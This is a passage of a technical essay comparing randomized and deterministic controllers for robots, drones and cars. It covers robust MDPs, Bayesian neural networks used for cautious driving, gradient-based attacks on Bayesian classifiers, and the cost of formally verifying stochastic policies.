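One bit of memory works better than the coin. The robot goes left first, then right if it has not reached the station. It needs 1.5 steps on average and never more than two, so it is certain to reach the station, whereas with the coin it does so only almost surely. A clock would work equally well, with the robot going left on odd steps and right on even ones. The result of Chatterjee and colleagues predicts this, because it holds for hidden states as long as the controller remembers its observations.

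The coin-flipping controller also depends on mistakes being harmless. If there are stairs at each end instead of walls, the first wrong move ends the run. The coin-flipping controller, the controller with memory and both fixed rules then fail half the time, and only a better sensor would help.

### Opponents who predict the controller

Suppose a drone reaches a fork just as a pursuer has to commit to one of the branches. The pursuer catches it if both choose the same branch. A pursuer who has studied the drone's software catches a deterministic drone every time, but a drone that flips a fair coin escapes half the time, whichever branch the pursuer chooses. The averaging argument fails here because the pursuer's choice depends on the controller. If the designer replaces the coin flip with a fixed choice, the pursuer will choose the same branch.

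The best probabilities are often uneven. Suppose a drone always escapes if it takes an unguarded left branch, but only half the time if it takes an unguarded right branch. If it goes left with probability q, it escapes with probability q when the pursuer guards the right branch and (1 − q)/2 when the pursuer guards the left. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the drone should take the better branch only one time in three, which guarantees it a one-in-three chance of escape. If the drone chose by flipping a fair coin, the pursuer could reduce that chance to one in four by guarding the left.

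The coin is useless if the pursuer sees which branch the drone takes before choosing. More generally, Chatterjee and colleagues report that deterministic strategies can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result when two opponents take turns and both see everything. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls a similar fact well known for its two-player win-or-lose games. Randomized strategies can be strictly better when the opponents move at the same time.

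Memory cannot always replace randomness against an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which a player must act in two states that look the same but need opposite actions, while the opponent sees everything. No deterministic strategy wins, even one that remembers every observation, because the opponent can predict the player's next action and steer the game into the state where that action is wrong. If the player instead chooses by flipping a fair coin, each attempt has a one-half chance of being right, so the player eventually wins with probability 1.

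A pseudorandom sequence works as well as a truly random one in practice if the opponent cannot predict it, which requires a secret seed. This secrecy conflicts with fixing the seed to simplify verification. If the manufacturer publishes the seed so that outsiders can check the drone, the pursuer can use it to predict the drone's random choices.

Even with a perfect coin, the drone isn't guaranteed to escape, because the pursuer may guess right. The coin improves only the probability of escape. This is valuable against a real adversary, but hazards such as gusts and worn tyres aren't chosen to exploit the controller's software.

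### Identical robots

Two identical robots must pass through a doorway that is wide enough for one. They run the same deterministic program and have the same sensor readings, so they always make the same choice. Either both go and block each other, or both wait. Memory does not help because both have recorded the same events. If each robot independently goes with probability one half, the chance that exactly one goes is one half on each attempt, so the first robot gets through after two attempts on average. With ten robots that each go with probability one tenth, the chance that exactly one goes is about 39 percent.

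The averaging argument still applies to the robots as a pair. Some fixed pair of coin sequences does at least as well as flipping coins, but the two sequences differ, so the robots are no longer identical. The robots need a difference between them, and serial numbers provide it more simply. If the robot with the lower number always goes first, the doorway clears at the first attempt, whereas coins could in principle keep the robots stuck for any length of time. Coins remain useful as a fallback for robots that cannot read or exchange numbers.

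McMahan lists coordination between agents among the strengths of deterministic controllers. This is compatible with the doorway example, because once something distinguishes the robots, they can plan around each other more easily if they are predictable.

### When the model itself is uncertain

The averaging argument assumes a single set of probabilities, but designers often have several candidate models and want a controller that does well even under the worst of them. In an example based on one from Grand-Clément, a cooling system has two valves, of which exactly one works, and the designer doesn't know which. The controller opens one valve each cycle and earns a reward of 1 if that valve works. A cycle takes two steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 percent.

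| Controller | Average total reward under the worse model |
|---|---|
| Always the same valve | 0 |
| A fair coin in every cycle | 2.37 |
| A fixed first choice, then the valve that works | 3.84 |
| A coin for the first choice, then the valve that works | 4.29 |

A controller that knew which valve works would earn 4.74. Under each model, one of the two fixed choices earns this much and beats the coin, but the winning choice differs between the models, so the averaging argument does not produce one deterministic controller that is good under both.

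A deterministic controller that learns from the first result earns 3.84, compared with 2.37 for the controller that keeps flipping a coin. Using a coin flip for the learner's first choice adds another 0.45. Learning stops being useful if the working valve can change before every cycle and the designer prepares for every possible pattern of changes. Grand-Clément shows that flipping a fair coin in every cycle is then the best choice.

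The coin's remaining advantage also depends on judging each controller by the model under which it does worst. If the designer instead gives each valve a 50 percent probability of being the working one, the unknown model becomes a hidden state with known probabilities. The averaging argument then applies again, and both learning controllers earn 4.29 on average.

Researchers study such worst cases as robust Markov decision processes, in which an imagined opponent called nature picks the model from a permitted set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports a 2013 example by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in which all the best controllers are randomized. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also cites them in stating that deterministic controllers are not always enough for these problems.

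The valve example uses an s-rectangular set, in which nature picks the model separately for each state, but the effects of different actions in the same state can be linked. The valves are linked because if one fails, the other works. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature picks separately for each state-action pair. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that some deterministic controller is then always optimal.

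The valves show why this may not be a point in favour of deterministic controllers. If nature picks separately for each valve, it can make both fail, and every controller then earns nothing in the worst case. The deterministic controller matches the coin only because the larger set removes the knowledge that made the coin useful, which was that the valves cannot both fail. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* describes s-rectangular sets as less conservative and says that they typically lead to better performance. However, *Robust Markov Decision Process* proves that deterministic controllers are enough for r-rectangular sets, which link the uncertain probabilities in a different way.

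Grand-Clément compares the two types of rectangular problem to games with different timing. In the (s,a)-rectangular game, nature sees the action before choosing the consequences. In the s-rectangular game, both players move simultaneously, so nature knows the controller's probabilities but not the action drawn. The adversary in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem on rewards has the same limited knowledge, so their robustness result also depends on the drawn action staying hidden.

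Whether nature can respond to the coin flip therefore depends on the machine. A fixed physical fact cannot change in response to a draw. Which valve works was settled before the controller flipped its coin, so the coin picks the working valve half the time on average, whichever valve it is. A human opponent who watches the machine move, however, may well be able to respond. The draws must also be independent of the uncertain facts, and the journal version of *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* builds this independence into its random device. A controller that takes its random bits from a sensor could violate this requirement if the same disturbance affects both the sensor and the machine.

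Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann also prove that, for any measure of risk that is averse to unknown probabilities and meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which some random decision beats every deterministic one. This rules out a universal theorem in favour of determinism, but it does not show how often such problems occur, so a designer still has to check whether the problem at hand is one of them.

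### Conditions and substitutes

The table assumes that the remaining conditions of the averaging argument hold in each row.

| Condition | Can randomness help? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, one objective, and either a fully observed state or memory | No | Nothing needed |
| The same, with a ban on any unsafe run | No | Nothing needed |
| Limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure | Yes, by raising reward within the allowance | A fixed rota across runs, or an unpredictable sensor reading |
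| States that look alike, and no memory | Yes, if mistakes are recoverable | One bit of memory, a clock or a better sensor |
| Opponent who knows the rule but not the draw | Yes | Seeing the opponent's move first |
| Opponent who sees the action before moving | No, if the controller also sees everything | Nothing needed |
| Identical robots that block each other | Yes | Serial numbers and a priority rule |
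| Several possible models, judged by the worst, with linked effects | Often | Learning from results, for much of the benefit, or probabilities for the models |
| Several possible models, with the worst effect chosen separately for each action | No | Nothing needed |

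## Whether caution under uncertainty requires random weights

A controller should be careful in situations that its training data did not cover, and many researchers use Bayesian neural networks for this purpose. Networks drawn from the posterior tend to give similar outputs in familiar situations and different outputs in unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A controller becomes cautious if it measures this disagreement across many draws and follows a fixed rule, such as slowing down when the disagreement is high. Acting on a single draw does not make it cautious, even though the draw comes from the same posterior.

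### Varied speeds and low speeds

Suppose a car approaches a bend, and its posterior for the highest safe speed is a Gaussian with a mean of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. If the posterior is accurate, the true limit behaves like another draw from the same distribution. A car that samples its speed from the posterior therefore goes too fast on half of such bends, as does a car that drives at the mean speed. The average excess over all bends is 5.6 km/h for the sampling car and 4.0 km/h for the car that drives at the mean speed.

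A rule could instead choose the speed that is safe with 95 percent probability, which is about 44 km/h. If the standard deviation doubles to 20 km/h, the rule slows the car to about 27 km/h. The sampling car's speeds spread out in both directions, but it still goes too fast half the time, so greater uncertainty doesn't make it more careful. Acting on a draw can still be useful for learning, as in Thompson sampling, but learning is a different purpose from caution.

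### An obstacle that half the networks pass on the left

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) also considers an obstacle that a car is equally likely to pass on the left or the right. Suppose this is because half the networks drawn from the posterior steer left and half steer right. The obstacle is 20 steps ahead, each step moves the car 0.1 metres sideways, and the car must be at least 1 metre to one side to get past.

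| How the controller uses the posterior | What happens if both sides are clear |
|---|---|
| Takes the mean steering angle | Drives into the obstacle |
| Draws one network and keeps it | Passes on the left or the right |
| Draws a new network at every step | Hits the obstacle in about 96 percent of runs |
| Takes the most probable angle, with ties going left | Passes on the left |
| Brakes when the networks disagree | Stops |

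Drawing a new network at every step does almost as badly as taking the mean because the moves to the left and right mostly cancel. The 96 percent figure depends on the networks staying evenly split as the car moves. If they begin to agree once the car is off-centre, the first few draws determine which side it takes, and it is more likely to get past.

The example is evidence against careless averaging as much as careless sampling. A single draw and the deterministic rule that takes the most probable angle both work here, but only because both sides are clear. If only one side is clear and the networks disagree about which, the car that keeps one draw crashes half the time, while the car that brakes stops whichever side is clear.

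The braking rule has its own drawbacks. It stops the car even when both ways round are safe, because disagreement can mean either that both options are good or that the right one is unknown. It also needs a safe fallback such as stopping, which is usually possible for a car on a quiet road but not for an aeroplane in flight.

### Disagreement as a warning in simulated driving

Michelmore and colleagues tested such a rule in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their controller turns a small greyscale camera image into one of a set of steering angles. Only its final layers are Bayesian, and it is deterministic because it takes the most likely angle.

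They measured two kinds of uncertainty. Decision confidence is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior steers within a small distance of the chosen angle. Mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If half the networks put all their probability on left and half put it all on right, mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If every network gives each side 50 percent, it is zero because the predictions are identical, even though each one is uncertain.

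The rule turns these measurements into actions:

- Below 60 percent confidence, the car brakes and asks the operator to take over.
- Between 60 and 70 percent, it slows down and alerts the operator.
- At 70 percent or more, it drives normally, unless the mutual information is above 0.45, in which case it slows down.

In the obstacle example, confidence in either direction is 50 percent, so the car brakes.

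In the main test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle, and uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached. In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated probability of a safe run was 0.00 without the rule and 0.90 with it, each with an error margin of 0.05. In the conditions used for training, the estimated probability with the rule was 1.00 and the car never triggered a request for the operator to take over, so the added caution had little downside there.

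This is good evidence that a rule based on disagreement can prevent collisions, but it doesn't show that the rule needs a Bayesian network. Michelmore and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler warning, such as one based on a single network's confidence. They also set the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty changed on the approach to the obstacle, which makes the test easier than one with a new kind of hazard.

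In a second test, three controllers trained only on clear days had to steer a car through the first exit of a roundabout in different weather. Each used a different approximation of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, gave a safety probability of 0.77. Variational inference, which here fits a Gaussian to the posterior, gave 0.91. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave 0.58, mainly because it failed in the rain. Michelmore and colleagues attribute HMC's weak result to its wide variance, which can help in collision avoidance. A wide posterior is useful as a warning, but it does not by itself keep the car on a safe path.

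### How much the simulations guarantee

The error margins come from a Chernoff bound, which gives the number of simulated runs needed for a chosen precision. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ that the estimate is further off, the designer needs

n > (1/(2θ²)) log(2/γ).

A margin of 0.05 with a γ of 5 percent requires 738 runs, and a margin of 0.001 with the same γ requires about 1.8 million. With a margin of 0.05, an estimated safety of 1.00 could still mean one failure in 20 runs, which would be unacceptable on a public road.

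The result is a probabilistic guarantee for runs up to a fixed time T in the simulated scenario. It does not cover what happens after T or in weather the simulator models incorrectly. The guarantee applies to any controller whose runs the designer can simulate, including a randomized one.

The same bound applies to decision confidence, which the car also estimates from a finite number of draws. Error in this estimate can make the controller random again. If the true confidence is 62 percent and the car draws 100 new networks for each image, the estimate falls below the braking threshold of 60 percent about 30 percent of the time, so the car may brake on one occasion and not on another in the same state. A designer who wants a deterministic controller can draw the 100 networks once, store them and use them for every image. The estimate may still be wrong, but it is repeatable, and a verifier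 can treat the stored networks and the rule as one large deterministic controller.

### The claim that Bayesian networks resist attacks

Some researchers have proposed that Bayesian networks also improve safety by naturally resisting adversarial attacks. These attacks change an input slightly, for example by altering the pixels of a camera image, to make a network give the wrong output. Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes raise the network's loss (its measure of error) fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones.

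*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti et al., 2020) proved that gradient-based attacks fail in an idealised limit, with unlimited data and a large enough network. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all pixel patterns. In this limit, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly on the surface, so its loss does not change along it. Off the surface the networks differ, but for each network whose loss rises in some direction, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the prior favours neither, the slopes cancel in the average, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

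This protection comes from averaging, so even if it held in practice, it would not justify acting on random draws. In the experiments, individual networks had gradients far from zero. If a controller acts on one draw, the theorem does not protect it against an attacker who knows which network the controller drew.

Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code and found errors that had weakened the attacks. Correcting the errors gave very different accuracies on attacked images.

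| Network and attack | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent. The corrected PGD attack used 40 steps instead of the original 15, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. But Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods and found no significant advantage over deterministic ones. Under PGD on MNIST, for example, an HMC network classified 0.6 percent of images correctly and a deterministic network 1.1 percent.

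Two of the errors were technical: the code applied the softmax function twice, and very large numbers made many gradients zero. The third was that the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, whereas a stronger attack uses the loss of their average prediction. Suppose one network gives the correct digit a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 10 percent. A small change to the image lowers the first by a tenth of its value, to 81 percent, and raises the second by a tenth, to 11 percent. With the usual logarithmic loss, the two effects almost cancel in the average loss, but the average probability falls from 50 to 46 percent, so the attack is making progress. In the theorem's limit, all the networks make the same prediction for the image, so the two losses are equal.

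Feng and colleagues therefore dispute only the evidence that the theorem protects real networks, not the theorem itself. Carbone and colleagues themselves wrote that the limit is never reached in practice and that no rigorous test shows how close a network is to it. More recent work treats robustness as something designers must build in. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for instance, fits the posterior to inputs altered according to a model of the attacker.

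### Attacks on the warning itself

An attacker can also target the disagreement that a cautious rule relies on. Feng and colleagues designed an attack that makes the network wrong and then lowers its reported uncertainty. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, had the network reject the most uncertain ones, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over many rejection rates. This average would be 87.5 percent for a perfect detector of attacks, 50 percent for random rejection, and 12.5 percent for a detector that rejected all the clean images first. On MNIST, the HMC network scored 60 percent and the other three Bayesian networks scored between 18 and 27 percent. On two harder image sets, every Bayesian network scored below 50 percent, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

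In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small Bayesian network trained on digits. The network's uncertainty is normally higher for letters than for digits, but small changes to the images almost removed the difference. Raising the uncertainty for digits was easier than lowering it for letters.

If a car brakes when it is uncertain, an attacker can cause unnecessary stops by raising its uncertainty. This is easier and usually less dangerous than lowering the uncertainty, which can prevent a necessary stop. However, a sudden stop on a motorway can also cause a crash.

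Despite these results, disagreement can still be useful against ordinary hazards such as fog, whose effects on the camera are not designed to deceive the network. Without an attacker, the same Bayesian networks of Feng and colleagues were good at rejecting pictures of clothing mixed in with digits, scoring about 84 percent out of a possible 87.5. But a rule based on disagreement needs other protection if someone may tamper with the inputs.

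### A Bayesian model with a deterministic controller

A designer can also use uncertainty in a safety proof, without a random controller. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, the Bayesian network models the machine:

next state = f(state, action; weights) + noise.

The paper considers only deterministic controllers, which may depend on the time step, because this problem always has an optimal controller of this kind.

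The aim is a lower bound on the probability that the machine reaches a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At step N, it is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps, it is 1 in the goal region, 0 in unsafe states, and otherwise

V_k(x) = average of V_{k+1} over the possible next states.

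Suppose a robot is two moves from its goal. The first move succeeds with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.95, and the robot crashes if either fails. Its probability of reaching the goal is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, with two moves left and 0.95 with one move left.

For a Bayesian network, computing this average exactly is not feasible. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain how to bound it:

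1. Divide the states into small cells, and start with a bound of 1 for the goal cells at the last step.
2. For each earlier cell, find boxes of weights that lead from every state in the cell, under all noise up to a chosen limit, to cells whose bounds lie in a known range.
3. Multiply the posterior probability of each group of boxes by the lowest bound in its range, and add the results.
4. Multiply the total by the probability that the noise stays within its limit.

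Suppose boxes with 80 percent of the posterior lead to cells with a bound of at least 0.9, and boxes with another 10 percent lead to cells with a bound of at least 0.5. The method counts the remaining 10 percent as failures. If the noise stays within its limit with probability 0.99, the new bound is 0.99 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.76. The method uses these boxes only to measure how much of the posterior supports the safety claim, whereas the safe weight sets of Lechner and colleagues restrict what the controller does.

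The bound can be far below the true probability. Wicker and colleagues use a probability of 0.99 for each coordinate of the state. With two coordinates, each step therefore lowers the bound by at least 2 percent, and a machine that needs ten steps to reach its goal cannot have a bound above 82 percent, however safe it is. A wider noise limit reduces this loss but makes it harder to find suitable boxes.

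The 2023 paper also searches for the controller with the highest bound. In its hardest test, the search more than quadrupled the number of states with a certificate and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability, compared with controllers trained only on data. These gains are in provable safety, and actual safety may have changed less. According to the paper, the method does not yet scale to the most advanced reinforcement learning environments.

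### When the model redraws its weights

The two papers assume that the model draws new weights at every step. This simplifies the mathematics, but the physics of a real machine does not change from one step to the next.

Suppose the posterior is evenly split between a car that drifts 0.1 metres to the left at every step and one that drifts 0.1 metres to the right, and the controller does not correct the drift. If the model redraws the direction at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the car gets 1 metre from the centre within 20 steps in only about 5 percent of predicted runs. The real car drifts in the same direction at every step, so it is always 1 metre from the centre after ten steps.

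Redrawing can also make the prediction too pessimistic. Suppose 10 percent of the posterior consists of models in which the next step causes a crash, and the other 90 percent of models in which no step ever does. Redrawing the weights at each of ten steps gives a 35 percent chance of survival, while keeping them fixed gives 90 percent.

### Safety for a stated share of the posterior

Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, keep the unknown model fixed throughout a run. They extend barrier functions, which limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe region. An ordinary barrier function applies to one model, while a Bayesian control barrier function requires an action that satisfies the limit for every model in a credible set, which contains at least 1 − η of the posterior probability.

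The proof applies the ordinary barrier theorem to each model in the credible set, which shows that the machine stays safe for all time under that model. These models have at least 1 − η of the posterior probability, so if the posterior is right, the real machine stays safe with probability at least 1 − η.

A deterministic safety filter can be stricter when there is less data. In a continuous version of the lane-keeping car, the position x changes at the rate d + u, where u is the steering and d is an unknown constant drift to the right. The distance to the right-hand limit is h = 0.9 − x, and the barrier condition requires u ≤ h − d. If the posterior for d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the drift is below 0.2 with a probability of about 98 percent, so the filter requires u ≤ h − 0.2. At 0.1 from the limit, the car must then steer back at a rate of at least 0.1. If more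 data reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, the condition becomes u ≤ h − 0.04, and at the same distance the car may still steer outwards at up to 0.06.

The remaining η is the probability that the real drift is outside the credible set, not a share of trips. If the drift is outside the set, the guarantee fails on every trip for that car and for every other car with the same drift. All the cars in an identical fleet could therefore be unsafe at once, whereas failures caused by independent random actions would be spread across the fleet.

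Leung and Paré apply the idea to machines whose stored energy is an unknown function learned from data. The uncertainty affects both the safe region and the predicted motion, so they give each its own allowance and add the two. Allowances of 5 percent each guarantee safety for at least 90 percent of the posterior. In a less cautious setting, with 50 percent each, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the simulated machine stayed safe. In repeated simulations of a mass on a spring, violations became more common as the allowances grew and less common with more training data. The observed rate was furthest from the predicted one when the allowances were small, the setting a safety engineer would want to use.

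*Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the posterior in a similar way to plan ahead. Its controller chooses the plan with the lowest cost under the worst parameter values in a credible interval. As data arrive and the interval shrinks, the plans become less conservative. Neither method needs to sample an action to be cautious.

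### What the posterior has to get right

All these guarantees depend on the posterior. Leung and Paré assume that the true system is among the models they consider and that their credible sets are calibrated, so a 95 percent set contains the truth with 95 percent probability. The prior matters for both assumptions. If it gives zero probability to an icy road, the posterior will too, regardless of the data, and a certificate for 99 percent of the posterior will not cover ice.

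Safety also depends on how accurately the posterior is approximated. In the drift example, suppose the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 but the approximate one has a standard deviation of 0.05. The filter then allows for a drift of 0.1 instead of 0.2 and covers about 84 percent of the true posterior instead of 98 percent. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds hold only for the specific network they trained and its approximate posterior. The proof therefore shows how safe the controller would be if that model were right. A controller that acts on random draws from the same approximate posterior would have the same problem.

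*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, to decide whether to trust a proposed setting for a safety filter. It sets the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which calibrates the threshold on data that the networks did not train on. This limits how often the controller rejects a prediction in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar conditions, the networks can still agree on a wrong prediction, and the threshold does not limit how often this happens.

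## What randomness costs the verifier in practice

Several research groups have built tools that prove probabilistic guarantees for controllers that sample their actions. Sampling can make these proofs slower, restrict them to short runs or loosen their bounds. How much sampling hinders verification depends on the method and on how random the environment already is.

### Turning infinitely many states into a finite model

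Bacci and Parker verify controllers that choose at random among a few actions, such as braking and accelerating, in environments where each action has one certain result. The state is continuous, and the network gives slightly different probabilities in each of infinitely many states, so the verifier has to treat whole groups of states together:

1. It encloses the starting states in a polyhedron, a region with flat sides such as a rectangle.
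2. For each action, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network gives that action anywhere in the polyhedron.
3. If the two bounds are too far apart, it splits the polyhedron and repeats step 2 for each part.
4. For each action, it computes a new polyhedron that contains every state the action can lead to.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the new polyhedra until it has covered the chosen number of time steps.

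Suppose the network's score for braking exceeds its score for accelerating by 2 to 4 throughout a polyhedron. Softmax then gives braking a probability of 88 to 98 percent and accelerating a probability of 2 to 12 percent, so the verifier has to follow both actions. If the controller always took the action with the higher score, the verifier would only need to check that the difference is positive. It could then follow braking alone and leave out the softmax function, which mixed-integer linear solvers cannot represent exactly.

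The finished model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The verifier works backwards from the last time step and computes the highest failure probability that the ranges allow. Suppose a controller with three actions can move from the current group to three others:

| Next group | Failure probability from there | Permitted probability of going there | Worst case |
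|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10–30% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20–60% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 30–50% | 30% |

The verifier first assigns each group the lowest probability in its range, which uses up 60 percent of the total probability. It then assigns the remaining 40 percent to the most dangerous groups, up to their limits. The worst failure probability is 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 19 percent. The most favourable assignment would give 9 percent.

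### How loose bounds compound

A controller with a 1 percent chance of failing at each step fails within 20 steps in about 18 percent of runs. If the verifier can show only that the chance is at most 5 percent per step, its 20-step bound for the same controller is 64 percent. This error adds to the real risk, which also accumulates over long runs under Gaussian noise.

The looseness has two causes. First, the verifier assumes that each run is always in the state of its group where the network is most likely to choose a dangerous action. Second, the polyhedra contain states that no run can reach, and the verifier carries these states into every later step.

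Smaller groups reduce both errors, but the verifier must process more of them. Sampling makes the number of groups grow quickly. With two actions to choose from at each step, more than a million sequences are possible after 20 steps, though many lead to overlapping groups that the verifier can merge. Under a deterministic controller, a group has more than one successor only if the controller takes different actions in different parts of it.

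### Two and a half hours for seven steps

Bacci and Parker tested their method on three control tasks, with a limit of three hours per proof. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, tiny by current standards. The proofs covered 20 steps for a bouncing ball that the controller has to keep moving, 7 steps for a car that has to follow another without hitting it, and 6 steps for an inverted pendulum.

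For the car, refining the groups lowered the bound on the failure probability from 0.62 to 0.031 but raised the run time from 29 to 152 minutes. At least 95 percent of the first bound therefore came from loose analysis rather than the controller's behaviour.

Those two results differ in the shape of the groups, whether the verifier merged them, and how far apart the probability bounds could be before it split a group. Another comparison changes only the splitting threshold. With octagonal groups and no merging, a stricter threshold cut the bound to about a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.031, and roughly tripled the run time, from 52 to 152 minutes.

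The remaining 0.031 could be mostly real risk or mostly looseness, and simulation could help show which. If 10,000 simulated runs from one starting state had no failures, the true probability of failure from that state would be below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the proof covers every starting state in the permitted region, including those that nobody simulated.

For the bouncing ball, the bound was 0.0, so randomness did not weaken the result. But softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so if the zero is exact, any controller with the same actions would also be safe over those 20 steps from the same starting states. The result shows that the method can recognise a safe case, but it is little evidence of how well this controller chooses actions. With a larger region of starting states and rectangular groups, the bound rose to 0.63.

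### Deterministic controllers over unlimited time

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) had earlier verified deterministic controllers on related tasks. They trained the controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in which controllers sample actions during training, but verified the version that always takes the highest-scoring action.

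Their verifier also follows polyhedra step by step. It stops when every new polyhedron lies inside the region it has already covered. That region is then an invariant set, and if it contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for unlimited time. Each proof had to finish within 300 seconds.

| Task | Controllers proved safe | Average time of successful proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
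| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor errors | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The successful cruise-control proofs without sensor errors covered an average of 467 steps before the region closed. The sampled controller's proof took almost 60 times as long and covered only seven steps, which is 0.7 seconds of driving at the 2021 study's step length of 0.1 seconds.

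This contrast is weak evidence of how much harder sampling makes verification, because the two studies differ in much more than the controller. They used different starting regions, time limits and shapes for the groups, and the 2021 study used a pole balanced on a moving cart instead of an inverted pendulum. The choice of shape alone can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the 2021 study, the cruise control proofs failed with rectangles and octagons, and worked only with a shape that tracks the distance between the cars and ignores their positions on the road, which never repeat as the cars drive on.

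The studies also address different questions. The 2021 verifier checks whether any run can end in a crash. For a softmax controller in the cruise-control task, a crash is always possible, because a run in which the controller accelerates at every step has positive probability and eventually hits the car in front. A verifier for such a controller has to compute the probability of a crash, which requires the ranges and the backward calculation that the deterministic proof avoids.

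Deterministic controllers can also become hard to verify when their inputs are uncertain. When measurements of distance and speed could be wrong by up to 0.05, the number of cruise controllers proved safe fell from 20 to 5. Near a decision boundary, a small measurement error can change the chosen action, so the verifier has to check both actions. Some of the other 17 controllers may still be safe, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

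### One trained controller, sampled and unsampled

A fairer test compares two versions of one trained controller in the same environment. Gross and Spieker (2024) did this for three simple games in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program begins at the starting state, gets the network's action probabilities, and adds every next state with positive probability. It repeats this for each new state until none are left.

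The program multiplies the controller's probabilities by those of the environment. If the controller goes up with probability 30 percent and going up leads to a certain state with probability 20 percent, the probability of reaching that state by going up is 6 percent. Storm, an existing model checker, then computes the answer for the complete model. The program can handle networks of any size because it only queries them. However, it needs discrete states and actions and a controller without memory.

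The table gives the results for the most probable action first and for sampled actions second.

| Game and question | Probability | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the player cross the road? | 0.7 and 0.7 | 123 and 496 | 2.5 s and 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: does the climber ever collide? | 0.0 and 1.0 | 8,192 and 40,960 | 146 s and 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 0.84 and 0.84 | 625 and 15,625 | 1.5 s and 1,325 s |

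In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall. The climber never collides if it always takes the most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. If a designer verified only the deterministic version and then deployed the sampled one, the safety proof would not apply to the deployed controller.

The question had no time limit, however, so the result does not show how soon the sampled climber collides. A controller with a one-in-a-million chance of collision at every step would also get 1.0. A limit of 100 or 1,000 steps would have been more informative.

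The equal results in the other two games are only weak evidence that sampling is harmless. In Avoidance, both versions collide in 84 percent of runs, so the controller is bad with or without sampling. Gross and Spieker also report only one trained controller per game.

Sampling's effect on computation is clearer. In Avoidance, it multiplied the number of states by 25, the number of transitions by about 100 and the time by almost 900. In all three games, the sampled controller's model had as many states as a model of the environment that allowed any action at any time. Training had made some states unlikely but none unreachable.

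Part of the extra time may come from the software. Storm built and checked the whole Avoidance environment, without the controller, in two seconds, so most of the 1,325 seconds probably went into querying the network state by state and assembling the model. Gross and Spieker suggest that a better building process could reduce that time.

### Bounding a probability with one function

A supermartingale certificate avoids following the runs at all, much as an invariant set does for a sure guarantee. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and has three properties:

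- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average of V after one step is no higher than V now.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 5 cents, plays only fair or unfavourable games, can't go into debt and stops on reaching a dollar. On average, the gambler ends with at most 5 cents, so the chance of reaching a dollar is at most 5 percent.

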